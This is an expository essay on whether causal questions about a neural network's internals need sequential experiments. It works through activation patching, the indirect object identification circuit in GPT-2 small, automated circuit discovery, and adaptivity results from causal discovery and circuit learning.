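# Do Causal Questions About a Model's Internals Require Sequential Experiments?

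## What would it mean for a causal question to need sequential experiments?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Its basic experiment is an intervention, in which researchers disable or replace one part of the network, run it again, and measure how much the output changes. Accounts of the work usually describe a series of these experiments, with each result suggesting the next. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the earliest studies as hypothesis-driven and iterative. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to write down the common method and put "an extensive and iterative series of patching experiments" at the centre of it. It is less obvious that the experiments have to be run in sequence. Because a network is software, anyone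 with a copy can repeat an experiment many times, in any order, and might just as well list many experiments in advance and collect all the results at once.

### Components, ablation and patching

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Every layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Each head and MLP computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector, so at any depth the vector is a running sum of the earlier components' contributions. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score, or logit, for every token in its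 vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

A component is any part of this machinery that a researcher can intervene on, usually a head or an MLP layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by today's standards but still often studied, has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, for a total of 156 components. Each component feeds into all the later ones through the residual stream, and *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports that this produces roughly 32,000 connections.

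The simplest intervention is ablation, which disables a component by replacing its output with something uninformative. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used the component's average output over a set of similar sentences, which removes what varies from sentence to sentence and leaves the rest. Replacing the output with zero gave noisy results. Zero also removes the average value, which later components may rely on as a kind of constant.

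Ablation is still imprecise because it can damage information other than the fact being studied. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that when a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its internal state also carries the information that the text is English and that the sentence is about a location. Activation patching is narrower because it uses two prompts that differ in only one fact. It copies a component's output from the run on one prompt into the run on the other and measures the change in the answer.

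Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set the procedure out as three runs. Take "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt, the one that shows the behaviour, and "The Colosseum is in" as the counterfactual prompt. The measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose, with invented figures, that the clean run gives +4 and the counterfactual run gives −2. The third run uses the counterfactual prompt again, but with the output of one MLP layer copied in from the clean run, and now the difference is +1. The score is the distance that the patch moved the answer, divided by the distance it could have moved it:

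(1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it restored the clean answer completely. Patching a component late in the network also restores part of what earlier components did, because its clean output was computed from theirs. Scores for different components therefore overlap and need not add up to 1, so this layer's score of 0.5 does not mean that it contributes half of the effect.

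Copying clean values into a counterfactual run, as in this example, is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts counterfactual values into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy cases to show that these are different experiments. If the output needs both A and B, denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B still has the wrong value, but noising either one breaks it. If either A or B is enough, noising A alone doesn't break the behaviour, but denoising either one restores it. A researcher who runs only one of the two experiments can therefore miss a component completely. The remedy in these two cases is to run both experiments on every component, which doesn't require knowing any earlier results.

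Researchers usually intervene on a model's internals to find a circuit, a subset of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. The standard test of a circuit is faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour survives when researchers ablate or patch everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average. When they ablated all heads except the 26 in their proposed circuit, the gap changed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. How well a circuit accounts for a behaviour is always a matter of degree. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that the typical circuit explains 60 to 80% of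 the variance in behaviour, and that few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once.

### Fixed batteries and sequential designs

A fixed battery is a set of interventions that the experimenter chooses in full before seeing any result. In a sequential design, later interventions depend on earlier results. Many designs fall between these two, and theoretical computer science can measure where they fall by counting rounds. In *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*, Canonne and Gur (2017) do this for algorithms that test a large object using a small number of queries. A round is a batch of queries sent together, after which the algorithm may choose the next batch. A fixed battery has one round, and a fully sequential design has as many rounds as queries.

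Much interpretability work consists of large batches of experiments run in few rounds. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to patch the whole residual stream first, layer by layer, then single components, then the connections between them. A researcher could write down each stage's sweep beforehand, and only the choice of where to look more closely depends on earlier results. Canonne and Gur note that if each experiment takes hours and many can run in parallel, an experimenter may sensibly prefer to run more experiments in fewer rounds.

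It also matters who or what picks the next intervention. In a rule-driven sequence, a written algorithm picks it. ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. It cuts one connection by substituting the value from a counterfactual prompt, then measures how much further the output distribution has moved from the intact model's. If the extra movement is below a preset threshold, ACDC leaves the connection out permanently; otherwise it restores the connection before testing the next. Each test runs on the network left by earlier tests, so the procedure is sequential by any definition, but nobody has to understand anything along the way. On a task about comparing years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Khadka's system, which also works without hypotheses, replaces the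 written rule with a small trained network that cuts up to 30 connections at a time, or all the remaining connections leading out of a component, and checks faithfulness after each cut.

A judgement-driven sequence does depend on hypotheses, because a person or an AI agent interprets the results and chooses the next intervention based on that interpretation. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) is an example. Given a component of a known circuit, it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses about what the component does, and proposes experiments to distinguish between them, often with its own prompts. It averaged 4.5 iterations per component.

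People easily confuse the need for sequential experiments with the need for a scientist or an agent to choose them. Evidence that circuit-finding works better in sequence supports only the first, which a loop in a script could meet, and the second needs a further argument.

### Three readings of "require"

On the logical reading, some causal question about a network cannot be answered by any fixed set of experiments, however large. That is false whenever the list of possible interventions is finite and fixed. Patching a run doesn't change the model's weights, so an intervention gives the same result whether it comes first or last. A researcher could therefore run every intervention on the list and record the results in a table. Any sequential design over that list could then be replayed by looking up each result in the table, and it would reach the same conclusion. Conmy and colleagues report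 one task on which the order in which ACDC visited the connections affected what it found. But the order affected only which interventions ACDC tried, not what result any particular intervention would have given.

The same point holds as a theorem for yes-or-no queries. A sequential procedure has one possible first query, two possible second queries (one for each answer), four possible third queries, and so on. *Testing of Index-Invariant Properties in the Huge Object Model* (2022) gives the total for q queries in a lemma as at most 2^q − 1, and a fixed battery can include them all. Three sequential queries can therefore be replaced by at most seven fixed ones, and ten by at most 1,023. Patching scores are not yes-or-no answers, so the number of possible queries grows faster, and the length of the list itself is a better limit.

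Needing sequential experiments can also mean that a fixed battery of experiments would answer the question, but only with far more runs. In GPT-2 small, there are 156 ways to ablate one component and 12,090 ways to ablate two. The number of possible subsets is 2^156, or about 9 × 10^46, which is far too many to test. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem within their own 26-head circuit. A strict check of its completeness required testing every subset of those heads, about 67 million in total, so they tested a sample instead.

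A made-up network of 156 components shows how sequential experiments can save runs. The network gives the right answer when D works and at least one of A and B works. Noising A alone does nothing, because B still works. Denoising A alone does nothing either, because D is still wrong. The same holds for B, so single-component sweeps in both directions reveal D but not A or B. A researcher working in two rounds can first noise every component once (156 runs) and discover D. The second round holds D at its clean value in the counterfactual run and denoises each of the other components alongside it (155 runs). This reveals A and B after 311 runs in total. The obvious fixed battery that would reveal them denoises all 12,090 pairs. Cleverer fixed batteries may need far fewer runs, so the fair comparison is between the best fixed battery and the best sequential design. The difference between those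 two is called the adaptivity gap. The two-round plan also follows preset rules, so even a real saving of this kind would give no reason to involve a person or an agent in choosing the experiments.

On the invention reading, a causal question needs sequential experiments when nobody would think of the right experiment before seeing earlier results. This can happen with prompts because, unlike a model's components, they don't come as a fixed list. Patching only detects components that respond to the difference between two prompts, and somebody has to think of that difference. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This pair finds components that handle the leader's identity but misses any that register only that the answer should be a country. The number of possible prompts is finite, since a model has a limited vocabulary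 and input length, so prompts don't make sequential experiments necessary on the logical reading. But there are far too many prompts to write out, let alone test.

This makes invention a claim about experimenters more than about networks, so it is harder to test. Someone with a better imagination, or a better stock of prompt templates, would need the earlier results less. Some evidence suggests that thinking of an experiment is a separate difficulty from running it. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) held a workshop, described in *PatchLens*, in which thirteen philosophy graduate students used a simple technique for reading a model's intermediate states. The students posed questions and wrote single prompts without much trouble, but struggled to design experiments that would support a general conclusion. However, they were novices, and nobody compared those who worked from earlier results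 with those who did not.

### Which questions are in dispute

The readings are not equally relevant to every question about a model. Which components matter is the easiest question for a fixed battery to answer. The exploratory sweep that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, one component at a time across the whole model, is already a fixed battery. Anything it misses is missed because components combine, as A, B and D did above. The list of interventions needed to find out how components combine is finite but impossibly long, so the argument there is almost entirely about how many experiments it takes.

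Questions about what a component computes are different, because an experimenter has to vary the input in ways that distinguish between possible functions, and there is no list of those functions. On the IOI task, Haklay and colleagues' agent wrote sentences with other verbs to test whether a head responded only to acts of giving. A standard battery could have included those verbs, but the invention reading is about whether anyone would have thought to include them.

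The last common question is whether an account of the model holds on new inputs. Testing an account requires having one first, but the test can be designed before the account exists. Heimersheim and Nanda's confirmatory test adds noise to everything outside the proposed circuit, over a wide range of prompts, and checks whether the behaviour persists. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring whether a component's effect stays the same when the prompts are paraphrased. Both tests are templates that a script can fill in once the circuit has been proposed. This takes one extra round of experiments and no judgement, unless no template covers the inputs on which the account would fail.

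Whether causal questions need sequential experiments affects how the work can be automated. If a fixed battery of experiments is enough, a script can run it and a language model can explain the results in a single pass, so much of this work doesn't need an AI agent that chooses its own experiments. Haklay and colleagues built such a one-shot system as a baseline for their agent, and the two performed comparably across six published circuits.

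## How was the best-known language-model circuit found, and which steps depended on earlier ones?

Wang and colleagues described the order in which they found the parts of the IOI circuit, and usually why they ran each experiment. They sorted its 26 heads into seven classes. They started with the heads that write the name into the output, then worked backwards to the heads that steer those, and then to the earlier heads whose output the steering heads use. A final knockout experiment revealed heads they had missed. Because they described the order, we can ask what they already had to know before each experiment, and whether a list of experiments written before any results would have included it.

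### Choosing the sentences

The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. Before the blank, every sentence mentions the subject (John) twice and the indirect object (Mary) once, so the answer is the name that isn't repeated. As a source of replacement values, they also generated sentences without this clue, using the same templates with three different names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

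They settled on the three-name sentences only after a misleading result. The companion post *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object* explains that they first ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary IOI sentences. The heads that detect the repeated name then seemed to matter very little. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so the average still indicated that some name was repeated, though not which one. The ablation therefore left much of these heads' contribution in place.

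A first-day list built on that average would have been wrong about these heads, no matter how many interventions it included. Repeating each ablation with two or three different reference sets could have avoided the mistake, and doing so requires no earlier results. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial that retraces the IOI analysis with a standard software library, recommends trying several counterfactuals for a similar reason.

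### Heads that write the name

When a researcher patches a head in the ordinary way, every later component responds, so the result mixes the head's direct effect on the answer with its effects through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them. It tests one connection, from a sending head to a receiving point, which is either an input of a later head or the final residual stream. The procedure is:

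1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and store every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with the sender's output taken from the three-name run and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Record what arrives at the receiving point.
3. Run the IOI sentence once more, replacing only the receiving point's value with the recorded one. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference between the two names.

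Freezing the other heads blocks every route that passes through a third head, but MLP layers still recompute, so a "direct" connection may run through them. The researchers averaged each measurement over more than 200 sentence pairs.

They first tested the connection from each head to the output. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, clearly raised the logit difference, and two others, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered it. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.) This sweep requires only a task, a metric and a reference set, so any sensible list of experiments written on the first day would include it. Another method gives nearly the same answer with less computation. The final logits are almost a linear function of the residual stream, so a researcher can calculate each head's direct contribution from an ordinary run, without intervening. In a TransformerLens calculation on eight prompts, 9.6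 and 9.9 were the strongest positive heads, and 10.7 and 11.10 were the strongest negative ones.

The sweep showed which heads mattered but not what they did. Wang and colleagues found that the three positive heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. They guessed that these heads copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, they used the heads' weights to calculate what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads "name mover heads" and the two that write against the attended name "negative name mover heads".

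The copying test was designed to check an interpretation, but it can be run on all 144 heads without knowing which ones matter, and comparing a head with the average requires scores for other heads. Researchers could have put the test on a list of experiments written on the first day if they had thought copying worth measuring.

### Heads that steer the name movers

An attention head has three kinds of input, which it uses to form queries, keys and values. It compares the query at the current token with the key at each earlier token to determine how much attention each token receives. It then copies a mixture of the tokens' values, weighted by attention. Any of the three inputs could carry the information that makes the name movers copy "Mary" rather than "John".

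Wang and colleagues tested only the queries. The name movers appeared to just copy names, so their values seemed to need no further explanation. Mary appears early in the sentence, so her key was unlikely to carry much information about which name is the answer. Path patching from each earlier head into the name movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the researchers patched all four connections at once, the name movers' attention shifted from Mary towards the first John. They called these heads the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

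No one could have aimed this sweep at the name movers before identifying them. But a script could have taken the strongest heads from the output sweep and patched into their queries, keys and values without anyone knowing that those heads copy names. Because the researchers had interpreted the heads, they ran one sweep instead of three, which left the keys and values untested.

Interpretation did more work in the next experiment. The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second John, and the researchers suspected that they pass on two different signals. One is the name itself ("avoid John") and the other is the position of its first occurrence ("avoid that place in the sentence"). In the ordinary comparison both signals change together. So the researchers built six sets of sentences in which the position signal was original or inverted, and the name signal was original, random or inverted.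 They patched the outputs of the four heads from each set and measured the logit difference:

| | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits the six results with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

The position variable is 1 when the position is original and −1 when it is inverted, and the name variable is 1, 0 or −1. Position has more than twice the weight of name.

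The case for needing earlier results is stronger for this experiment than for any other in the study. The researchers built the sentences to separate two signals, and they had little reason to think of those signals before finding the heads that carry them. But the original templates already came in both name orders, and a systematic researcher might have varied the order and the names independently from the start. That is easier to see in hindsight, and we can't know whether anyone would have done it in 2022.

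A later method reduces the need to guess what information a head carries. *InversionView* (2024) trains a separate decoder to generate inputs that would produce nearly the same activation in a given head, and a researcher then looks for what those inputs have in common. On the IOI heads, the information it recovered agreed closely with Wang and colleagues' account, including the position signal. The same procedure works for any head, so it could be planned on the first day, with the interpretation left until afterwards. But this test wasn't a blind rediscovery, because Wang and colleagues had already identified and described the heads.

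### Heads that detect the repeated name

The S-inhibition heads carry the position of the first John without attending to it, so they must get that information from earlier heads. Wang and colleagues path patched into their queries, keys and values, and found that the values mattered most. Of the four heads that stood out, two attend from the second John to the first, and the researchers called them duplicate token heads. The other two attend from the second John to the token just after the first John.

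They recognised that second pattern from earlier research on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by raising the probability of B after A B … A. Induction heads depend on previous token heads, which record at each token what came before it. So the researchers looked for previous token heads by path patching into the induction heads' keys, and found heads 4.11 and 2.2. The earlier research gave them a reason to run this experiment, but it was the same sweep with a new receiving point, and a script working backwards would have reached it without that research.

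To check the labels, the researchers ran the model on 100 random tokens repeated twice and scored every head on how much it attended to the previous token, to the earlier copy of the current token, and to the token after that copy. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the highest previous-token scores. The two duplicate token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, ranked in the top three for attention to the earlier copy, and the two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, ranked in the top five for attention to the token after it. None of these scores uses an IOI sentence, so a researcher who knew the earlier work could have computed them all at the start and used them to make a short list of heads to watch.

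In this task, the induction heads supply the position of the repeated name rather than a prediction of the next token. This surprised Wang and colleagues, and the scores wouldn't have shown it. They confirmed it by reusing the idea behind their six sets of sentences. Patching the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop they had seen with the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position produced less than 8%. This test does depend on the earlier discovery of the position signal, since it is hard to imagine anyone proposing it for induction heads otherwise.

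### The knockout that revealed backups

Most classes contained several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any by knocking out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although the model should have failed if these heads did the copying. They then repeated the output sweep with those heads still knocked out and found eight more heads, the backup name movers, that had taken over much of the copying.

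The order of the experiments mattered more here. There are 487,344 ways to choose three heads from 144, so a list of triples written in advance would have to be enormous to be sure of including this one. However, a rule written at the start would have selected it: remove the three heads with the largest positive effect, then sweep again. Applying the rule requires the earlier measurements but no theory of what the heads do. The researchers' own theory didn't predict the backups either. They were checking for copies of the name movers they had missed, and the result surprised them.

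Some joint knockouts don't depend on earlier results. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of those layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. Researchers could have planned this experiment in advance, because the MLPs after the first are an obvious group to test.

The researchers used a written rule themselves when they tested whether the circuit was complete. They removed the same subset of heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when the researchers removed ten random subsets and when they removed whole classes of heads. A greedy search, which built up a subset one head at a time by choosing the most damaging of ten random candidates, found subsets for which the gap between the circuit and the model reached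 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from different classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. The greedy search ran ten times and tried hundreds of subsets, while the random method tried ten, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the larger gap came from choosing each head based on earlier results and how much from trying more subsets.

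### How much the order saved

One can roughly count the path patching tests from the layer numbers, because a head can receive input only from earlier layers and Wang and colleagues patched into each class of receiving heads as a group.

| Receiving point | Heads that can feed it | Inputs tested | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 144 | 1 | 144 |
| Name mover heads | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| S-inhibition heads | 96 | 3 | 288 |
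| Induction heads | 72 | 2 | 144 |
| Output, after the knockout | 141 | 1 | 141 |

Working backwards therefore needed 837 tests. If the researchers had instead listed every connection from one head to another on the first day, counting queries, keys and values separately, the list would have had 28,512 entries, plus 144 for the output. That is about 34 times as many tests, and the list still wouldn't have included the sweep after the knockout. Distinguishing between token positions, as the researchers did, would have made the full list about 16 times as long.

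The saving is not decisive for a model this small. Adding the MLP layers and the input gives the graph of about 32,000 connections that researchers later searched automatically. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) cites a time of 8 minutes on a single GPU for ACDC to find an IOI circuit using 50 examples. The paper's own method takes 5 seconds, because it scores the connections from the stored activations of one ordinary run, with no patching. The speed doesn't show that the scores are right, but it makes a long list of measurements practical on GPT-2 small.

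Short lists of experiments also recover much of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched each head once, using prompts with the names exchanged, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With logit difference as the metric, they detected seven heads: one name mover, three S-inhibition heads, one induction head and both negative name movers. All seven belong to the published circuit and span its early, middle and late parts. But the sweep missed two of the three name movers, and it doesn't show how the heads connect. In TransformerLens' tutorial, patching the residual stream at each layer and token showed that the relevant information is at the second "John" until layers 7 and 8, where it moves to the final token. These layers contain the S-inhibition heads. Neither sweep required finding the name movers first.

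### The three-step workflow

Conmy and colleagues drew a general workflow from the IOI study and others like it:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produces it, and a metric.
2. Fix the graph, which means deciding what counts as a component: whole heads, their separate inputs, or single neurons, with or without a distinction between token positions.
3. Patch repeatedly to remove components and connections that the behaviour doesn't need.

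This has become the standard description. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) teach it in their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, with IOI as the example. In Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction, the published IOI circuit has 1,041 connections, or about 3% of the graph.

Earlier results most obviously guide later experiments within the pruning step, where researchers use the outcome of one patch to choose where to look next. Conmy and colleagues add that researchers also repeat all three steps with a slightly different dataset or level of detail until they are satisfied with the explanation. In the IOI work, Wang and colleagues changed their reference sentences after an odd ablation result, and they built the six sets of sentences only after they had found the S-inhibition heads. Khadka treats the first two steps as settled once for each behaviour, which is reasonable for an automated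 search but doesn't match how the IOI circuit was found.

The difference matters because automation has mostly dealt with pruning. ACDC automates only that step, and Conmy and colleagues left varying the counterfactual prompts to future work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes automated methods in general as scoring connections, selecting a subset and evaluating it, with no step for interpreting what the parts do. The success of a pruning script is therefore weak evidence that new prompts can also be chosen without interpretation.

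### What one case can show

Wang and colleagues worked in sequence, but that doesn't prove they had to. They say only that starting at the output was the easiest way to uncover the circuit. Working in small steps is also pleasant when experiments take seconds, and TransformerLens presents short feedback loops as one of the attractions of the field, so researchers would probably work this way even if a set of experiments fixed in advance did equally well. If someone had recovered the circuit from such a set without already knowing the answer, that would have shown that sequence was unnecessary for this circuit.

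The case is also unusual. Wang and colleagues chose IOI largely because it is a crisp, algorithmic task, and they call this kind of research "streetlight interpretability" because it selects behaviours that are easy to see. A more diffuse behaviour might offer fewer clear intermediate findings to build on, or it might make a fixed list less useful, and we can't tell which from one circuit.

The sequential work also did not reach a complete explanation. In a comment on the companion post, one of the researchers reports that about 50% of the logit difference survived a later test by causal scrubbing. This stricter method replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. The original experiments also missed some connections because the indirect object never appeared twice in a prompt. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization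 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) repeated the path patching analysis on sentences that mention the indirect object two or three times. The model reused every component of the original circuit, but the new circuits needed 10 extra connections for two mentions and 20 for three.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict that repeating the indirect object would confuse the model. On sentences that did this, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. One of them found these examples after about an hour's thought, but they also say they could have found them without the circuit, given more trial and error. So even the study's most direct use of the circuit is weak evidence that the circuit was necessary.

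The missing comparison between fixed and sequential experiments would be difficult to run on the IOI circuit now. A fixed set of experiments that found heads other than the original 26 wouldn't necessarily have failed, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found on another task that repeated searches return different circuits that perform the same computation. The IOI circuit is also widely known. When Haklay and colleagues asked GPT-5 about it, the model described the name mover and S-inhibition heads from memory. A fair comparison would need a circuit that neither the people nor the models involved had seen before.

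## When does choosing each experiment after the last one save experiments?

Suppose one player picks a whole number from 1 to 1,024 and another has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. If any yes-or-no question is allowed, ten are enough, and the second player can write them all down before hearing an answer. For example, the player could give each number a ten-digit binary label and ask, for each digit, whether it is a 1. Choosing each question after hearing the last answer can't improve on this, because nine yes-or-no answers distinguish only 2^9 = 512 possibilities.

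Now suppose the rules allow only comparisons, such as "Is the number greater than 300?" Ten questions are still enough if the player chooses each one after hearing the last answer, since each can halve the remaining range. But a list written in advance needs all 1,023 comparisons, because without the comparison with 300 the player can't tell 300 from 301, and leaving out any other comparison creates the same problem.

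The adaptivity gap is therefore zero in the first game and 1,013 questions in the second. The unknown number is the same in both, so the difference comes from the permitted questions. A question about a binary digit halves the remaining possibilities whatever the other answers are, while a comparison does so only if the player already knows roughly where the number lies.

### Which way the arrows point

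A problem in causal discovery, the study of how to work out which variables cause which, closely resembles the second game. Researchers draw variables as points and causal links as arrows between them. Observation alone can often show which variables are directly connected, but it leaves the direction of many arrows unknown. An intervention sets a variable to a value that doesn't depend on its usual causes. Any directly connected variable that responds is an effect of the one that was set, and the others are its causes.

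Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, worked out how many interventions an experimenter needs when the number of rounds is limited. Their simplest example is a path, with each variable connected to the next. If two arrows met head-on at a variable, observational data would already show a distinctive statistical pattern. Without that pattern, the path has a single source with every arrow pointing away from it, and the experimenter only has to find that source. Setting one variable shows whether the source is to its left, to its right, or the variable itself, so binary search finds the source among 1,024 variables in about ten interventions.

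A fixed plan has to work wherever the source is, so its interventions must form a separating system, meaning that for every connected pair of variables, at least one intervention sets exactly one of the two. Setting both hides their connection, and setting neither doesn't test its direction. If each intervention sets a single variable, the plan must include at least one end of all 1,023 connections. Each variable is an end of at most two connections, so the plan needs 512 interventions, one on every second variable.

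The gap shrinks if one intervention can set many variables. Setting every other variable at once sets exactly one variable in each connected pair, so a single intervention reveals all 1,023 directions. With a limit of 32 variables per intervention, a fixed plan needs 16 interventions. A sequential plan can use two. The first sets 32 evenly spaced variables, which narrows the source to a stretch of at most 31, and the second sets every other variable in that stretch.

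| Variables set per intervention | Fixed plan | Sequential plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 10 |
| Up to 32 | 16 | 2 |
| Any number | 1 | 1 |

Even when each intervention sets only one variable, the experimenter can get most of the saving in fewer than ten rounds. Choo and Shiragur's strategy spaces each round's interventions evenly, so that whichever stretch contains the source is short. With two rounds, the experimenter can intervene on 24 evenly spaced variables, which leaves a stretch of at most 40 variables, and then on every second variable in that stretch. This takes 44 interventions instead of 512. With three rounds, 22 interventions are enough, with eight in the first round, eight in the second and six in the third.

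The general result compares such plans with the verification number, which is the smallest number of interventions that would confirm the true graph to someone who had already guessed it. On a path it is 1, because setting the source shows that both its arrows point outwards, and the other directions follow. No plan can be sure of finding a graph with fewer interventions than it takes to confirm it. For n variables and r rounds, with single-variable interventions, Choo and Shiragur's algorithm needs at most

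O(min(r, log n) · n^(1/min(r, log n))) × the verification number

The logarithm is to base 2, and the O means the formula omits a constant factor. For the path of 1,024 variables, the expression comes to 1,024 for one round, 64 for two, about 30 for three and 20 for ten. It stays at 20 for more than ten rounds because the formula caps r at log n, which is 10 here.

Choo and Shiragur also proved that no r-round algorithm can beat this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In their proof, an opponent places the source in the longest unresolved stretch after each round of interventions. If the first of two rounds uses fewer than √n interventions, some stretch of about √n variables remains, and the second round has to resolve all of it.

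The path is the worst case for this formula, and other graphs have a much smaller gap. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, studied experimenters who start without even knowing which variables are connected. If each experiment randomises one variable, experiments on any N − 1 of the N variables are enough, so the experimenter can choose them in advance. Adaptive strategies need just as many experiments in the worst case, which arises when every pair of variables is connected and the experimenter happens to pick, each time, a variable that all the untested ones influence. Randomising that variable reveals nothing about the order of the others.

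If one experiment can randomise any number of variables, log₂ N + 1 experiments are enough for N variables. The method uses the list from the first game. The experimenter gives each variable a binary label, then randomises every variable whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, every variable whose second digit is 1 in the second, and so on. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for any two variables some experiment randomises exactly one of them. A last run with no intervention shows which pairs are connected at all. For 1,024 variables, this takes 11 experiments instead of 1,023. With a limit of 32 variables per experiment, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives 111.

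These counts assume that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and that the experimenter has enough data to recognise every statistical dependence. They also assume that the experimenter sees how every variable responds in each experiment. If the experimenter sees only one result per experiment, the number of experiments saved by choosing them sequentially is different.

### Circuits that show only their output

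In the *value injection* model, an experimenter can set any internal wires of an unknown logic circuit but sees only its final output. The model came partly from genetics, where researchers can suppress or overexpress genes and observe the organism. It is also similar to activation patching with a single score, such as the logit difference. The experimenter's goal is to build a circuit that gives the same output as the unknown one in every possible experiment, even if its wiring is different.

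*Learning a circuit by injecting values* (2006) introduced the model and identified two classes of circuit that an algorithm can learn in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of wires. The first class allows any kind of gate, but each gate has a limited number of inputs, and the depth (the longest route to the output) grows only as the logarithm of the number of wires. The second class consists of fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, with no limit on the number of inputs to a gate.

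The main tool is the test path, a route from one wire to the output along which a change in that wire remains visible. Suppose the wire feeds an AND gate, whose output feeds an OR gate. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so the experimenter sets its other input to 1. An OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1, so the experimenter sets its other input to 0. With these side wires fixed, switching the first wire between 0 and 1 also switches the output.

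In *Learning Acyclic Probabilistic Circuits Using Test Paths*, Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues give an algorithm for shallow circuits that chooses all its experiments in advance. Using a test path requires setting the right side wires to the right values. The algorithm doesn't know these beforehand, so its experiments include every possible test path. For every sufficiently small set of wires, and every way of setting each wire to 0, to 1 or leaving it free, some experiment matches. The algorithm runs all the experiments before working out the gates. It needs to know the limits on depth and on inputs per gate, but not the wiring.

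Such a battery is polynomial in size but still large. In a circuit of 1,024 wires with a depth of 10 and two inputs per gate, a test path and its side wires can involve about 20 wires. Each wire can be fixed at 0, fixed at 1 or left free, which gives 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations, so the battery needs at least that many experiments. An experimenter who already knew the wiring and the gates could write down the right test path directly.

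Depth makes a fixed battery of experiments large, as an invented circuit shows. The circuit has 20 gates in a row. Each receives the signal from the previous gate and has one side wire of its own. The experimenter knows the wiring but not which gates are AND and which are OR. The experimenter can learn what the first gate does only if its output gets through the other 19. Each of those lets it through for only one setting of its side wire, which depends on whether the gate is AND or OR. Any of the 2^19 = 524,288 combinations of settings might be the right one, so a fixed battery has to include them all.

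Working backwards takes only 20 experiments. The experimenter sets the signal entering the last gate to 1 and its side wire to 0. If the output is 0, the gate is an AND, and if it is 1, the gate is an OR. The experimenter then knows which side-wire value lets the signal through that gate, and can test the one before it, and so on back to the first gate. This sequential plan saves more than half a million experiments, but it follows a short written rule.

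Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues (2008), in *Learning large-alphabet and analog circuits with value injection queries*, developed this kind of search for much more general circuits. Their Distinguishing Paths Algorithm starts at the output. Once it has an open path to a wire, it sets small groups of other wires to find that wire's inputs, then extends the path to each input and keeps the side settings that worked. For a circuit of n wires that can each carry s values, with at most k inputs per gate, it needs O(n^(2k+1) · s^(2k+2)) experiments. The bound doesn't grow with depth because the algorithm reuses paths it has already opened. The algorithm requires a circuit without shortcuts, meaning no wire feeds a gate both directly and by a longer route.

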